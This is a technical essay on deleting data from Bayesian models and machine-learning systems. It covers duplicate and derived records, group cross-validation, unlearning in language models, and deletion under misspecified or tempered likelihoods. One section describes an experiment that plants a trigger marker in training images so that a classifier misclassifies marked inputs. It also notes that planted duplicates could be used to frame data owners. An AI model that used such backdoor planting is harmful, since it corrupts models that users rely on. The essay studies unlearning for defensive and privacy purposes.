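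If two normal variables have standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ, learning one reduces the other's standard deviation to √(1 − ρ²), which is 0.31 when ρ = 0.95. Several weak correlations can add up to the same effect. If ten mutually independent variables each have a correlation of only 0.3 with the removed result, together they explain 10 × 0.3² = 0.9 of its variance and leave a standard deviation of 0.32, even though no single record would look closely related to the result.

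A small change in the posterior therefore doesn't show that the deletion removed the model's information about the result. In the example with correlated errors, deleting the 4 removed only a tenth of the precision, but the remaining reading of 2 still predicts the deleted reading with a standard deviation of 0.63. If the errors had been independent, the deletion would have removed half the precision, and the standard deviation of the prediction would have been 1.41.

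### Exact and near copies

Suppose a clerk accidentally enters one of the seven successes in the ten-trial experiment twice, so the file has eleven records. The effect of deleting one copy depends on how the model treats the two records.

- If the model treats the records as copies, the posterior is Beta(8, 4). Once one copy is in the data, the other is certain to match it, so its conditional factor is 1 for every θ. Deleting it leaves Beta(8, 4).
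- If the model treats the records as independent trials, the posterior is Beta(9, 4). Deleting one copy divides by θ and also leaves Beta(8, 4), in which the success still counts once.

Removing the success completely requires deleting both records, which should leave Beta(7, 4). The analyst divides the posterior by θ once if the model treats the records as copies, because the pair then contributed a single factor of θ, and twice if the model treats them as independent. Dividing by θ twice in the model that treats them as copies would leave Beta(6, 4), which also removes a success from another trial.

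Often nobody is sure whether two matching records are copies. If the model assigns a fixed prior probability of 0.5 to their being copies, the factor for the second success, conditional on the first, is 0.5 + 0.5θ. This factor varies with θ half as steeply as an independent trial's would, so deleting it removes only part of the evidence about θ that an independent success would provide.

Near copies behave almost like exact ones. If the errors of two readings have a correlation of 0.99, deleting one lowers the precision by about 0.005, and the other still predicts it to within 0.14. Records with matching values aren't necessarily copies. The other six successes look the same in the file, but they are separate evidence because they came from separate trials.

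### Summaries and reports of the result

A summary can act as a copy of a deleted reading, as the stored mean did in the earlier example with five readings. If the laboratory deletes the reading of 7.1 but keeps a note that the three readings averaged 7.0, the note and the other two readings determine the deleted one. The deleted reading's conditional factor is again constant, so the posterior doesn't change. If the note rounds the average to 7, the deleted reading could be anywhere from 5.6 to 8.6, which adds little to what the other two readings imply.

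Proportions that add up to one have the same problem. In *Automatic cross-validation in structured models* (2023), Adin, Krainski and colleagues analyse 301 samples of a small flowering plant, *Arabidopsis thaliana*, from Spain and Portugal. Four proportions describe each sample's membership of four genetic clusters. Deleting one does not remove its information, because the other three determine it. When Adin and colleagues test a prediction of one value, they therefore hold out all of that sample's values, along with those of any closely related samples.

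News reports and review articles are less precise copies of a result. Suppose an experiment has an unknown success rate θ, with a flat prior on θ, and it runs once and succeeds. A newspaper reports the success, and such reports are right 95% of the time, whether an experiment succeeded or failed. As long as the data include the result itself, the report adds nothing, and the posterior is Beta(2, 1), with a mean of 0.667.

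Correctly deleting the result but keeping the newspaper's report of it leaves a posterior proportional to 0.95θ + 0.05(1 − θ), with a mean of 0.65. The model also gives a 95% probability that the deleted trial succeeded. A second, independent report would raise this to 99.7%, but one copied from the first newspaper would leave it at 95%.

Dividing by the plain likelihood θ would instead return the flat prior, as if both the result and the report had gone. This is the wrong divisor for deleting the result alone, but the right one for deleting it together with everything derived from it. If s is a record that depends only on the result, then

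p(r, s | θ) = p(r | θ) × p(s | r)

and the second factor doesn't involve θ. The analyst therefore doesn't need to find every report to clear the result's evidence from the posterior for θ. The reports themselves still have to go, because anyone who reads them can learn the result. The shortcut also fails for a review article that adds evidence of its own.

### Leave-group-out cross-validation

Statisticians have the same problem when they test models, because a held-out observation is too easy to predict if closely related observations stay in the data. Liu and Rue (2024), in *Leave-Group-Out Cross-Validation for Latent Gaussian Models*, hold out a group of related observations with each one they predict. Their method applies to models in which each observation has a "linear predictor", a sum of normally distributed effects, such as place and season, that determines the observation's expected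 value.

When two normal variables have correlation ρ, learning one reduces the variance of the other by a fraction ρ². Liu and Rue therefore rank observations by the absolute correlation between their linear predictors and that of the held-out observation, usually calculated from the posterior. Observations with equal absolute correlations form a "level set", and the method removes the m sets with the highest absolute correlations. Adin and colleagues illustrate this with ten observations whose correlations with the first are 1, 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, −0.1, −0.1, 0 and 0. With the usually suggested m = 3, the method removes the first six.

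In a model with a single unknown mean, all the linear predictors are identical, so even m = 1 removes the whole dataset. In the ten-trial experiment, for example, every trial is evidence about the same θ, so the rule would delete all ten trials to hide one.

Liu and Rue avoid refitting the model for each group. They subtract the group's contribution from the posterior precision and divide the posterior for the hyperparameters by the group's conditional likelihood factor. This is exact for normal data with fixed hyperparameters, and in their simulations with other kinds of data it closely matched very long runs of a standard sampling method. The approximation assumes that removing the group won't change the posterior dramatically, so it is less suitable when the goal is a large change.

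One of their simulations uses a series in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus noise with variance 1. They found that predicting a single missing value from both sides is easier than forecasting one step ahead, and roughly equivalent to forecasting 0.4 steps ahead. If we ignore the small measurement error, the missing value has a standard deviation of 0.74 if its neighbours remain and 2.29 if the whole series is missing. Deleting two neighbours on each side raises the 0.74 to 1.27, and deleting nine on each side raises it to 2.03, so it takes about twenty deletions to hide one value almost completely.

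Adin and colleagues measured the effect by averaging the negative log predictive density of the held-out values, so a higher score means worse predictions. For 2,000 simulated temperatures, a time-series model scored 0.349 when they held out one value at a time and 0.823 when they held out groups with m = 3. The mean squared error rose from 0.12 to 0.30. The temperatures had a variance of about 1, so the retained data still explained roughly 70% of the variation in the values that the groups were meant to isolate.

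The effect on real data varied greatly. For dowry deaths in 70 districts of Uttar Pradesh, India, one spatial model's score rose only from 3.604 to 3.611, and a smoother model's score fell from 3.600 to 3.485. For daily wind speeds at 189 weather stations in Britain and Ireland, increasing m from 3 to 10 raised one model's score from 6,203 to 7,461. These scores appear to be totals for one month, which would make the increase about 0.21 per reading. To isolate one day's wind speed at a remote station, the method removed 50 readings, including all of that station's readings for the month.

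If the score changes little after the group is deleted, the neighbours may have contained little information about the held-out value, or more distant data may supply the same information. A developer who wants the model to be ignorant of that value should therefore compare the prediction after deletion with the prediction from no data, as well as with the prediction before deletion. The removed observation may also have influenced the choice of group, since the posterior correlations come from a model fitted to all the data.

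### Retraining with a copy still in the data

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Duplication*, tested the effect of deleting a set of training images while leaving a duplicate set behind. They added a visual marker to both sets and trained an image classifier to put marked images in a chosen wrong category. They then retrained the classifier from scratch without one of the sets and used the marker as a simple test, since a classifier never trained on the marker should not respond to it.

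On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the original classifier put 99.98% of the marked images in the chosen category. The retrained classifier still did so for 99.96%, and the result was the same on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. A cruder method, which trained the model on random wrong labels for the deleted images, reduced that share to 1.1% on CIFAR10 but also cut accuracy on ordinary test images from 69% to 12%, close to guessing among ten categories.

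Ye and colleagues also measured accuracy without the marker, but these results are harder to interpret. The retrained classifier correctly labelled 72.2% of the deleted images and 86.5% of their retained twins. A classifier gives identical images the same label, so the two sets can't have been exact copies in this test. The marker results don't depend on the copies being exact, because the retained set contained the same marker.

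They describe the outcome as a failure of retraining, the usual gold standard for unlearning. I think retraining worked and the request was too narrow. The retrained classifier was exactly what the retained data would have produced, and it learned the marker from those data. Their test of federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model on their own data, supports this. Retraining without one participant reduced accuracy on that participant's data from 98.6% to 14.8%, because the other participants' data did not replace what that participant's data had contributed.

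The experiment shows a practical danger for honest owners. Someone who plants a copy of another person's data and then requests its deletion can cite the model's behaviour as evidence that the owner ignored the request, because the original is still in the training set. Ye and colleagues assume that an owner who finds a duplicate will refuse the deletion to prevent this abuse. But if a company accidentally stored one person's record twice, it should delete both copies.

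### Scattered evidence in language models

Language models can also infer a fact from scattered evidence, though they aren't explicit Bayesian models, so a developer can't simply divide out a document's likelihood. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained models further on documents that each contained a small piece of evidence about an unstated fact. In one task, the documents gave only the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities, and the model could then identify the city as Paris. They found that models could make such inferences across five tasks without writing out any reasoning, sometimes even when a model couldn't do so from examples in its prompt. The tasks were artificial, and the researchers called for more realistic ones. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) places the finding alongside later evidence that models can describe behaviour they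 have learned from examples.

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, studied the same problem for facts that follow logically from other facts. Unlearning may remove the fact that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child but leave the facts that his father is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is her husband, which together imply it. The researchers tested four unlearning methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 100 fictitious people. To remove a single fact, each method either left enough other facts to deduce it or destroyed more than 20% of the unrelated facts. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, likewise warn that indirect questions can recover an unlearned fact. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists chains of related facts among the problems that current methods handle badly,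 but notes that most experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Newer work on larger models has found the same problem and a partial remedy.

### Choosing what else to delete

A developer who wants a model not to know a result has to delete other data until the model's predictive distribution for that result is close enough to the baseline. There are usually several ways to do this. In the family example, deleting either the fact about Wyatt's father or the fact about Camila's husband breaks the deduction. For more than half of the facts in their dataset, Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 different sets that would work, each with no unnecessary facts. Finding the best set can take an impractical amount of computation in large problems.

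Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, treat a model's knowledge as a network in which facts link people and things. They find the chains of facts that imply the target. Of the sets of facts whose removal would break every chain, they choose the one in which the model's total confidence is lowest, so the method tends to remove facts the model was unsure about. They tested this on 100 facts from the Harry Potter novels in two open models, Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B.

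The table gives results for one of the five unlearning methods. The forgetting score is 0 if the known chains are as strong as before and 1 if they are all broken. The other columns show how often the model gave the same answers as before about nearby facts that should have survived.

| Facts deleted | Gemma: forgetting | Gemma: nearby facts | Qwen: forgetting | Qwen: nearby facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
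| Target only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| Target and all supporting facts found | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.947 | 0.613 |
| Target and cheapest cut | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.891 |

On Gemma, deleting all the support worked almost perfectly but also changed about 80% of the answers about nearby facts. The minimum cut avoided most of this damage but left much of the support in place, though it worked considerably better on Qwen. On Qwen, the average forgetting score across the five methods fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200, possibly because the search missed more of the chains for the extra targets.

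These scores probably understate how much a determined questioner could recover, because they cover only the chains that the researchers identified. Confidence is also a poor measure of a fact's value, since a model may assign high confidence to trivial facts and low confidence to the important ones that a developer would want to protect.

Statistical groups can also leave out variables that help predict the result. Suppose the ten correlations of 0.3 in the example differ very slightly, so that each forms its own level set. With m = 3, Liu and Rue's rule would remove the result and only two of the ten related variables. The other eight would still explain about 72% of the variance. Using a fixed m would not reveal this remaining support, but checking the prediction after each deletion would.

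### The case for keeping retained evidence

Many people would object to deleting more than the removed observation, because a patient who withdraws a record has no obvious claim over what other patients' records show. Discarding those records would also lose evidence about which treatments work and could harm future patients.

I agree with this for most privacy requests, except for copies and derived records. A second copy of a patient's record is still that patient's record, and so is a note from which anyone could calculate it, but similar results from other patients are not. The difference is where the information came from. Similarity alone can't establish that, so a company needs to track which records derive from which.

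Deleting independent evidence can also make a model wrong instead of uncertain. In the earlier example with 95 successes in 100 trials, a developer could hide one success by deleting 90 of the successes, which lowers the prediction to one half. With a flat prior, the remaining five successes and five failures give a Beta(6, 6) posterior. It puts only 0.03% probability on a success rate above 0.9, although the full data strongly support such a rate. Deleting all 100 trials would also give a prediction of one half, but would leave a 10% probability of a rate above 0.9.

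Choosing which records to delete by their outcomes causes the error, because it leaves a biased sample. Deleting every trial of the experiment, or every paper on a particular synthesis, avoids this bias because the choice doesn't depend on the outcomes. It also removes more harmless knowledge, including failed attempts and safety warnings. For a hazardous result, that loss seems acceptable if the topic is narrow. If hundreds of papers in ordinary chemistry imply the result, deleting them all would remove much of the subject, and a filter that withholds dangerous answers would do less damage.

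## Misspecified likelihoods and the observation's true effect

A model is misspecified when no setting of its unknowns matches the process that produced the data. Most real models are misspecified to some degree, but that alone doesn't prevent exact deletion. A wrong likelihood cancels like any other factor if the analyst divides by the same one that went in. If the removed observation affected no other choices, the result is exactly the posterior that the same wrong model would give for the retained data, and the residual influence is zero. But the analyst would be wrong to treat the change in the posterior as the evidence the observation carried.

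### Ten readings with a shared error

Suppose a laboratory takes ten readings of one quantity with the same instrument, each with variance 1, and uses a flat prior. The readings share part of their error, so any two have a correlation of 0.5, but the model treats them as independent. In the model, each reading adds 1 to the posterior precision, so deleting one lowers the precision from 10 to 9, an apparent loss of a tenth of the information.

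The real information is one divided by the variance of the average reading. With a pairwise correlation of ρ, the variance of the sum of n readings contains n variances of 1 and n(n − 1) covariances of ρ. Dividing by n² gives

variance of the average = [n + n(n − 1)ρ] / n² = [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The precision is therefore n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). This is the effective number of readings, meaning the number of independent readings that would be equally informative.

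| Readings | Precision in the model | Effective number when ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 9 | 9 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.82 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.00 |

Deleting the tenth reading actually loses about 1% of the information. The effective number of independent readings can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here, because averaging doesn't remove the error that the readings share.

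Deleting a reading moves the posterior mean by the right amount, because the wrong model and the correct one both use the plain average. If the deleted reading was 1 above the average of the other nine, the mean falls by 0.1. That is about a third of the wrong model's standard deviation (0.32), but about a seventh of the correct model's (0.74).

Negative correlation has the opposite effect. With ρ = −0.05, ten readings are worth 18.2 independent ones and nine are worth 15. Deleting one reading therefore loses as much information as 3.2 independent readings provide, but the model's precision falls by only 1.

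### An outlier under two noise models

The choice of likelihood also changes how far the posterior mean moves when an outlier is deleted. Suppose five readings are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, the noise has variance 1 and the prior is flat. If the model assumes normal noise, the posterior has mean 2 and precision 5. Deleting the 10 moves the mean to 0 and lowers the precision to 4.

Now suppose the model instead assumes Student-t noise with four degrees of freedom, which makes large errors much more common, and a scale that keeps the variance at 1. The likelihood of a reading y is then proportional to [1 + (y − θ)²/2]^(−5/2), so the posterior is proportional to

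(1 + θ²/2)^(−10) × [1 + (10 − θ)²/2]^(−5/2)

Deleting the observation of 10 moves this posterior's mean only from 0.06 to 0. It also lowers the standard deviation from 0.345 to 0.343, so removing data very slightly reduces the uncertainty.

The difference comes from the slope of the log-likelihood, which determines how strongly a reading pulls on θ. For a reading at distance d from θ, the pull is d under normal noise and 5d / (2 + d²) under this Student-t noise. At a distance of 10, the pull is 10 under normal noise and 0.49 under Student-t noise.

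The earlier formula for how much a removed result's probability drops contained the ratio variance / mean², where the variance and mean are those of the result's likelihood under the retained-data posterior. *Predictive-Context LOO* (2026) calls this ratio the "deletion influence" and shows that it equals the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance, between the posteriors with and without the observation. For the reading of 10, the ratio is about 630,000 in the normal model and 0.03 in the Student-t model.

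Both deletions are exact and leave a mean of 0. If the instrument sometimes misfires, the Student-t model better describes how much evidence the 10 provided. The four retained zeros can't show whether the instrument misfires.

### What a wrong model converges to

Collecting more data doesn't correct a wrong likelihood. In *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) show that the posterior concentrates on θ*, the parameter value whose predictions have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. In large samples, the posterior is approximately normal and centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the data most probable. They show this for smooth models whose prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of θ*.

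Suppose the true value is 0, but one reading in five is a misfire that gives 10 and the rest give 0. The normal model converges to 2, and the Student-t model to about 0.05. After 1,000 readings, the normal model has a posterior mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.03. Exactly deleting one misfire moves the mean only to 1.992 and barely changes the standard deviation, so the posterior remains concentrated near the wrong value. Econometricians call θ* the "pseudo-true" value. *True and Pseudo True Parameters* (2026) points out that statistical guarantees about this value do not establish how it relates to the quantity a researcher wants to know.

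The posterior's width can also mislead. With one unknown, let V be the average curvature of the log-likelihood at θ* and J the variance of its slope there. In large samples,

posterior variance ≈ 1 / (nV)

variance of the estimate over repeated datasets ≈ J / (nV²)

The two expressions agree when the model is correct, because J then equals V. With several unknowns, the second expression becomes V⁻¹JV⁻¹ / n, which statisticians call the sandwich covariance because J is between two copies of V⁻¹.

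Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of a model that assumes normal noise with variance 1 when the real variance is σ². Here V is 1 and J is σ². If σ is 2, an interval containing 95% of the posterior probability covers the true mean in only about 67% of datasets, however large they are. If σ is 0.5, it covers the mean almost every time. Removing a reading always lowers the model's precision by 1, although with σ = 2 the reading supplied only 0.25.

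Müller (2013), in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, proposes replacing the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same centre but the sandwich covariance. He shows that this generally reduces the expected loss from decisions about the pseudo-true value in large samples. The replacement is no longer a prior multiplied by likelihoods, so an analyst who deletes an observation has to recalculate its centre and covariance from the retained data. (Another response to misspecification is to raise the likelihood to a power, which the next section covers.)

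### Influence from posterior covariances

Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance*, estimate the sandwich covariance from a single set of posterior draws. Give observation i a weight w by raising its likelihood to the power w, so that w = 1 includes it and w = 0 deletes it. As w changes from 1, the posterior mean of any quantity g(θ) changes at the rate

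Cov( g(θ), log p(x_i | θ) )

where the covariance is over the full posterior. If the draws with high values of g also make the observation more probable, the observation has been pulling g upwards.

Subtracting this covariance from the posterior mean approximates the mean after deleting the observation. For the outlier in the normal model, the covariance is (10 − 2) / 5 = 1.6, so the approximation lowers the mean from 2 to 0.4, while the correct value is 0. The approximation is linear, so its error can be large when one observation has a lot of influence.

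The covariance still depends on the stated likelihood. The infinitesimal jackknife reduces that dependence by judging the size of the effect from the variation among the actual observations. It multiplies each observation's covariance by n, takes the variance of the resulting scores and divides by n. This estimates how much the posterior mean would vary if someone collected the data again.

In the outlier example, the scores are −2 four times and 8 once. Their variance is 16, which gives a standard error of √(16/5), or 1.79, compared with a posterior standard deviation of 0.45. Deleting the 10 moves the mean by 4.5 posterior standard deviations but only 1.1 of these standard errors. The theory applies to large samples, and five readings are far too few, so the example only illustrates the method. The standard error would be 0 without the 10, so a laboratory that deletes the reading has to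 recalculate the standard error too.

Ohkubo and Iba (2026), in *PosCoSeA*, tested these methods on simulated counts that varied more than the fitted model allowed. They refitted the model without each observation in turn and compared the changes with the covariance approximation. The two rankings of observations had an average correlation of about 0.98. The refits used the same wrong model, so this agreement supports the approximation as a measure of influence within that model. The model's 95% intervals covered the true value in only 65% to 68% of datasets, while intervals based on the scores covered it in 91% to 95%.

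They also analysed counts of tits at 263 sites in Switzerland. For about 80% of the sites, removing that site alone changed the estimated national population by less than 1%, but removing any one of five other sites changed it by roughly 4% to 6%. A different set of sites had the most influence on the total at the surveyed sites. An observation's influence therefore depends on the quantity being estimated, even within one model.

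*Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2026) reports that posterior standard deviations were 12% to 83% too small in simulations with misspecified models. It recommends comparing them with the jackknife standard errors, since a large gap is a sign of misspecification.

Better standard errors can't correct an interval centred on the wrong value, though. In one of Ohkubo and Iba's simulations, the fitted model ignored variation in how easily observers detect animals. Its 95% intervals for baseline abundance covered the true value in 21% of datasets with 100 sites and 12% with 150. The score-based intervals did better, at 88% and 73%, but their coverage also fell with more data, probably because they were shrinking around the wrong value.

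The basic jackknife also assumes independent observations, so it would do worse than the model on the ten correlated readings. The shared error moves all the readings together and doesn't affect the differences between them, so the jackknife's standard error would typically be about 0.21, further below the correct 0.74 than the model's 0.32. *Valid standard errors for Bayesian quantile regression with clustered and independent data* (2024) extends the method to groups of related observations. But ten readings from one instrument form a single group, and no method can estimate the variation between instruments from one instrument.

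*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu et al., 2025) applies the same covariance to neural networks, including a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The method samples parameter values near those of the trained network and measures how the losses on two examples vary together. It matched the best older techniques at predicting the results of retraining experiments. It is useful for estimating a training example's effect where likelihood division isn't available, but the estimate depends on how closely the samples stay to the trained network. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no rigorous way to choose this yet.

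### Two meanings of "true effect"

An observation's "true effect" can mean the change it made to this model's posterior, or what it shows about the world under a better model. In the outlier example, the reading moved the estimate from the laboratory's normal model by 2. Judging by the Student-t model, it should have moved the estimate by only 0.06.

For privacy, the change in this model's beliefs is what matters, because the usual standard for deletion is a rerun of the same procedure without the observation, mistakes included. A company can't refuse to delete the 10 on the grounds that a better model would have ignored it, since the model it uses did not. Likelihood division meets this standard without requiring the correct likelihood.

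For hazardous knowledge, an observation's true effect matters more than its effect under the developer's model, because someone trying to recover a result can use a better model. In the example with ten correlated readings, the wrong model predicts the deleted reading from the other nine with a standard deviation of 1.05, while a model that includes the correlation predicts it with a standard deviation of 0.75. A developer who tested the deletion with the wrong model would therefore overestimate how well it had hidden the reading.

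A wrong model's predictions can even suggest that a result is missing from its data when it is still there. Before any deletion, the normal model in the outlier example gives another reading of 10 or more a probability of about one in seven trillion. A developer who checked only this prediction might decide there was nothing to delete. But the posterior mean of 2 still reveals the total of the five readings, as the stored mean did in the earlier rescaling example.

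The main objection to using a better model is that nobody knows which one is correct. Student-t models with different degrees of freedom would give the outlier different effects, and the retained zeros don't help to choose among them. A developer can at least test the deletion under several plausible models and act on the one that predicts the hazardous result best. The developer might then delete more than necessary, but relying on the original model could leave the result easy to recover.

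### Limiting a distrusted component

An analyst who distrusts part of a model in advance can limit its influence from the start. Carmona and Nicholls (2020), in *Semi-Modular Inference*, consider a model with two components, or modules. Data Z provide evidence about an unknown φ, while data Y provide evidence about both φ and a second unknown θ. If the analyst distrusts the module for Y, a "cut" model estimates φ from Z alone:

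p_cut(φ, θ | Z, Y) = p(φ | Z) × p(θ | Y, φ)

Suppose φ is an instrument's offset, and calibration data give it a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The instrument then measures a sample and reads 6, which is the sum of the offset, the sample's true value θ and noise. The prior for θ and the noise both have mean 0 and variance 1. Ordinary Bayesian inference raises the estimated offset to 2. The cut model keeps it at 0 and therefore gives a higher estimate of θ.

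Semi-modular inference raises the distrusted likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 when estimating φ, then estimates θ given φ in the usual way. Setting η to 0 gives the cut model, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary inference. In the example, η = 0.5 gives an offset of 1.5.

Deleting the reading of 6 from the cut model shouldn't change the offset's distribution, because the reading never affected it. To leave it unchanged, the analyst has to divide p(θ | Y, φ) by the reading's likelihood and rescale separately for each value of φ. Dividing the joint distribution by that likelihood and rescaling only once would wrongly move the offset's mean from 0 to −6.

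Cutting loses useful information when the distrusted module is actually sound. In the example, it leaves the offset's variance at 1, when the reading could have reduced it to 0.67. Carmona and Nicholls therefore choose η by how well the model predicts new data, which they estimate from the existing data by methods such as cross-validation. The removed observation can affect that choice, so dividing out its likelihood leaves its influence on η in place, as it does with a penalty chosen by cross-validation.

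## Tempered likelihoods and approximate posteriors

Carmona and Nicholls limit a distrusted module by raising its likelihood to a power. Many analysts treat the whole dataset this way, which gives the tempered posterior

p_η(θ | D, r) ∝ p(θ) × p(D | θ)^η × p(r | θ)^η

The learning rate η is the power to which the likelihood is raised. Setting it to 1 gives ordinary Bayesian inference, and setting it to 0 leaves the prior unchanged. With η = 0.5, two identical readings count as much as one reading does at η = 1.

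Deleting an observation r from a tempered posterior requires dividing by p(r | θ)^η, the factor r contributed. Dividing by the plain likelihood p(r | θ) removes too much if η < 1 and too little if η > 1. A similar mismatch occurs when the posterior is approximate, or when an analyst revises the noise level after fitting the model.

The usual reason for tempering is that a misspecified model can become too confident. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen showed in 2017 that a learning rate below 1 can make inference more robust to misspecification in small and moderate samples. Pier Giovanni Bissiri, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker had given a more general justification in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (2016). They replaced the likelihood with any loss that measures how badly θ fits the data, and chose the distribution Q that minimises

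η × (average loss under Q) + KL( Q ‖ prior )

If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the solution is the tempered posterior.

### Dividing by the wrong power

Dividing the tempered posterior by the plain likelihood of r leaves

p(θ) × p(D | θ)^η × p(r | θ)^(η − 1)

The removed observation's likelihood remains in the posterior with exponent η − 1. If η is above 1, the exponent is positive and part of the evidence remains. If η is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the observation counts as evidence against the values of θ that explain it best.

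Suppose the prior has mean 0 and precision 1, and an instrument with noise variance 1 gives readings of 0, 0, 0 and 6. Each tempered reading adds η to the posterior precision. The table shows the posterior mean before and after deleting the 6.

| η | All four readings | Dividing by the tempered likelihood | Dividing by the plain likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0 | −13.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −1.5 |
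| 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1.46 | 0 | 1.35 |

Here η = 0.5, and the prior mean and all three retained readings are 0, so a posterior mean of −1.5 shows that someone deleted a high reading. That reading was 6, because the posterior precision is 2, and 2 × (−1.5) = −3 must equal (η − 1) times the deleted reading.

The error is much harder to notice in a large dataset. With 999 zeros and one 6, the wrong deletion moves the mean from 0.006 to −0.006, a small shift compared with the posterior standard deviation of 0.045, but the same calculation still recovers the 6.

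Dividing out untempered likelihoods sometimes gives an obviously wrong result. With η = 0.1, the prior and the four readings give a precision of 1.4. Dividing out two untempered likelihoods leaves −0.6, and no distribution has a negative precision.

### Matching the learning rate

Montcho and colleagues prove that a deletion must use the rate at which the model learned the loss. They treat deletion as an optimization problem rather than a division. They look for the distribution Q that best balances the negated average loss of the removed data under Q against a penalty for moving away from the current posterior P. The penalty can be the average over P of g(Q/P) for any smooth convex function g with g(1) = 0.

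The argument then has three steps.

1. Sequential and joint deletion must agree, as in the example with correlated readings. Consider an unknown with only two possible values, and let a deletion move the probability of the first from p₀ to p. At the minimum, g′(p/p₀) − g′((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) equals the difference between the removed losses at the two values. Losses add up over successive deletions, so the left-hand side must add up too. Letting the starting probability approach zero gives φ(xy) = φ(x) + φ(y), where φ(x) = g′(x) − g′(1). The only continuous solutions are multiples of the logarithm, which makes the penalty a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

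2. With this penalty, the best Q is proportional to P × exp(v × loss) for some deletion rate v. For a negative log-likelihood, this means dividing by the likelihood raised to the power v.

3. Deleting all the data must restore the prior. Learning multiplied the prior by exp(−η × loss), so v must equal η.

The third step is necessary because deleting at the wrong rate can still give consistent results. In the example with η = 0.5, deleting the 6 and one of the zeros at the rate v = 1 gives precision 1 and mean −3, whether the analyst deletes them together or one at a time, in either order. The correct values are precision 2 and mean 0.

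Deleting every observation is also a practical way to test deletion software. In the example, deleting all four readings at the wrong rate leaves a precision of −1 instead of the prior's 1. Deleting one reading and adding it back would not reveal the mistake, because the same wrong factor is removed and then restored.

### Learning rates chosen from the data

The theorem assumes η is fixed, but analysts often choose it from the data. When they do, dividing out the removed observation's likelihood raised to the power η doesn't remove that observation's influence on η itself. The same is true of any other setting chosen from the data.

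A rule that Lyddon, Holmes and Walker proposed in 2019 shows the effect. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) says the rule chooses η so that the tempered posterior contains as much information as a bootstrap posterior, which comes from refitting the model with random weights on the observations. With one unknown, the rule gives η = V/J, where V is the curvature and J is the slope variance from the previous section.

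For the readings 0, 0, 0 and 6, V is 1 and J is the variance of the readings, 6.75, so η is 0.148. Deleting the 6 but keeping this η gives a posterior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.83. Rerunning the rule on the three zeros gives J = 0 and an infinite η. An analyst who caps η at 1 would get a standard deviation of 0.5. The old η reveals the deleted reading's size but not its sign, as did the laboratory's earlier estimate of the prior variance.

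For an ordinary hyperparameter, the better remedy was to give it a prior and estimate it jointly with the other unknowns. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, explain that this isn't justified for the learning rate η. For example, the likelihood of a discrete outcome is never above 1, so lowering η can only raise the tempered likelihood, and a joint posterior would favour a small η whatever the data showed. Rescaling the tempered likelihood to a total of one doesn't help, because it changes the model. Tempering and rescaling a normal likelihood with variance 1 just gives a normal likelihood with variance 1/η.

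Lee and colleagues instead fit the model to training data and use separate calibration data to get a posterior for the learning rate η. When the goal is prediction, this posterior is proportional to a prior for η multiplied by one predictive probability for each calibration observation. An analyst can therefore delete a calibration observation exactly by dividing out its predictive probability at each η. Deleting a training observation is harder, because it changes the predictions for every calibration observation. Lee and colleagues define a second posterior for η, designed to cover the pseudo-true value, so the best learning rate depends on what the analyst wants to do with the model.

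Predictions often contain very little information about η. In *Predictive Performance of Power Posteriors*, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove that the effect of η on predictions vanishes as the sample grows, provided η stays within fixed positive limits and the posterior concentrates. With 1,000 readings, noise variance 1 and a flat prior, the predictive variance of the next reading is 1 + 1/(1,000η), which is 1.002 for η = 0.5 and 1.0005 for η = 2.

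This result limits the damage from choosing η with the data if users see only predictions. The posterior itself still depends heavily on η, and is twice as wide for η = 0.5 as for η = 2. Cross-validation is also unstable when the scores for different values of η are nearly equal. In McLatchie and colleagues' small simulated samples, it mostly chose either 0 or infinity, so deleting one observation could plausibly move η from one extreme to the other. Lee and colleagues reply that information about η does accumulate in their setting, because they hold the training sample fixed and add calibration data.

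A rerun can also take a lot of computation. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes method refits the model at each learning rate in a grid every time it adds an observation. With 20 candidate rates and 1,000 observations, it requires 20,000 fits, and each later deletion requires nearly as many.

In *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, Zafar and Nicholls (2024) propose a rule that takes less computation. They simulate data from the fitted model, compare the simulated log-likelihoods with that of the real data, and select the smallest η that this check doesn't reject at the 10% level. The rule improved predictions in all their examples, which were about how word meanings change over time, but they don't claim that it works in general.

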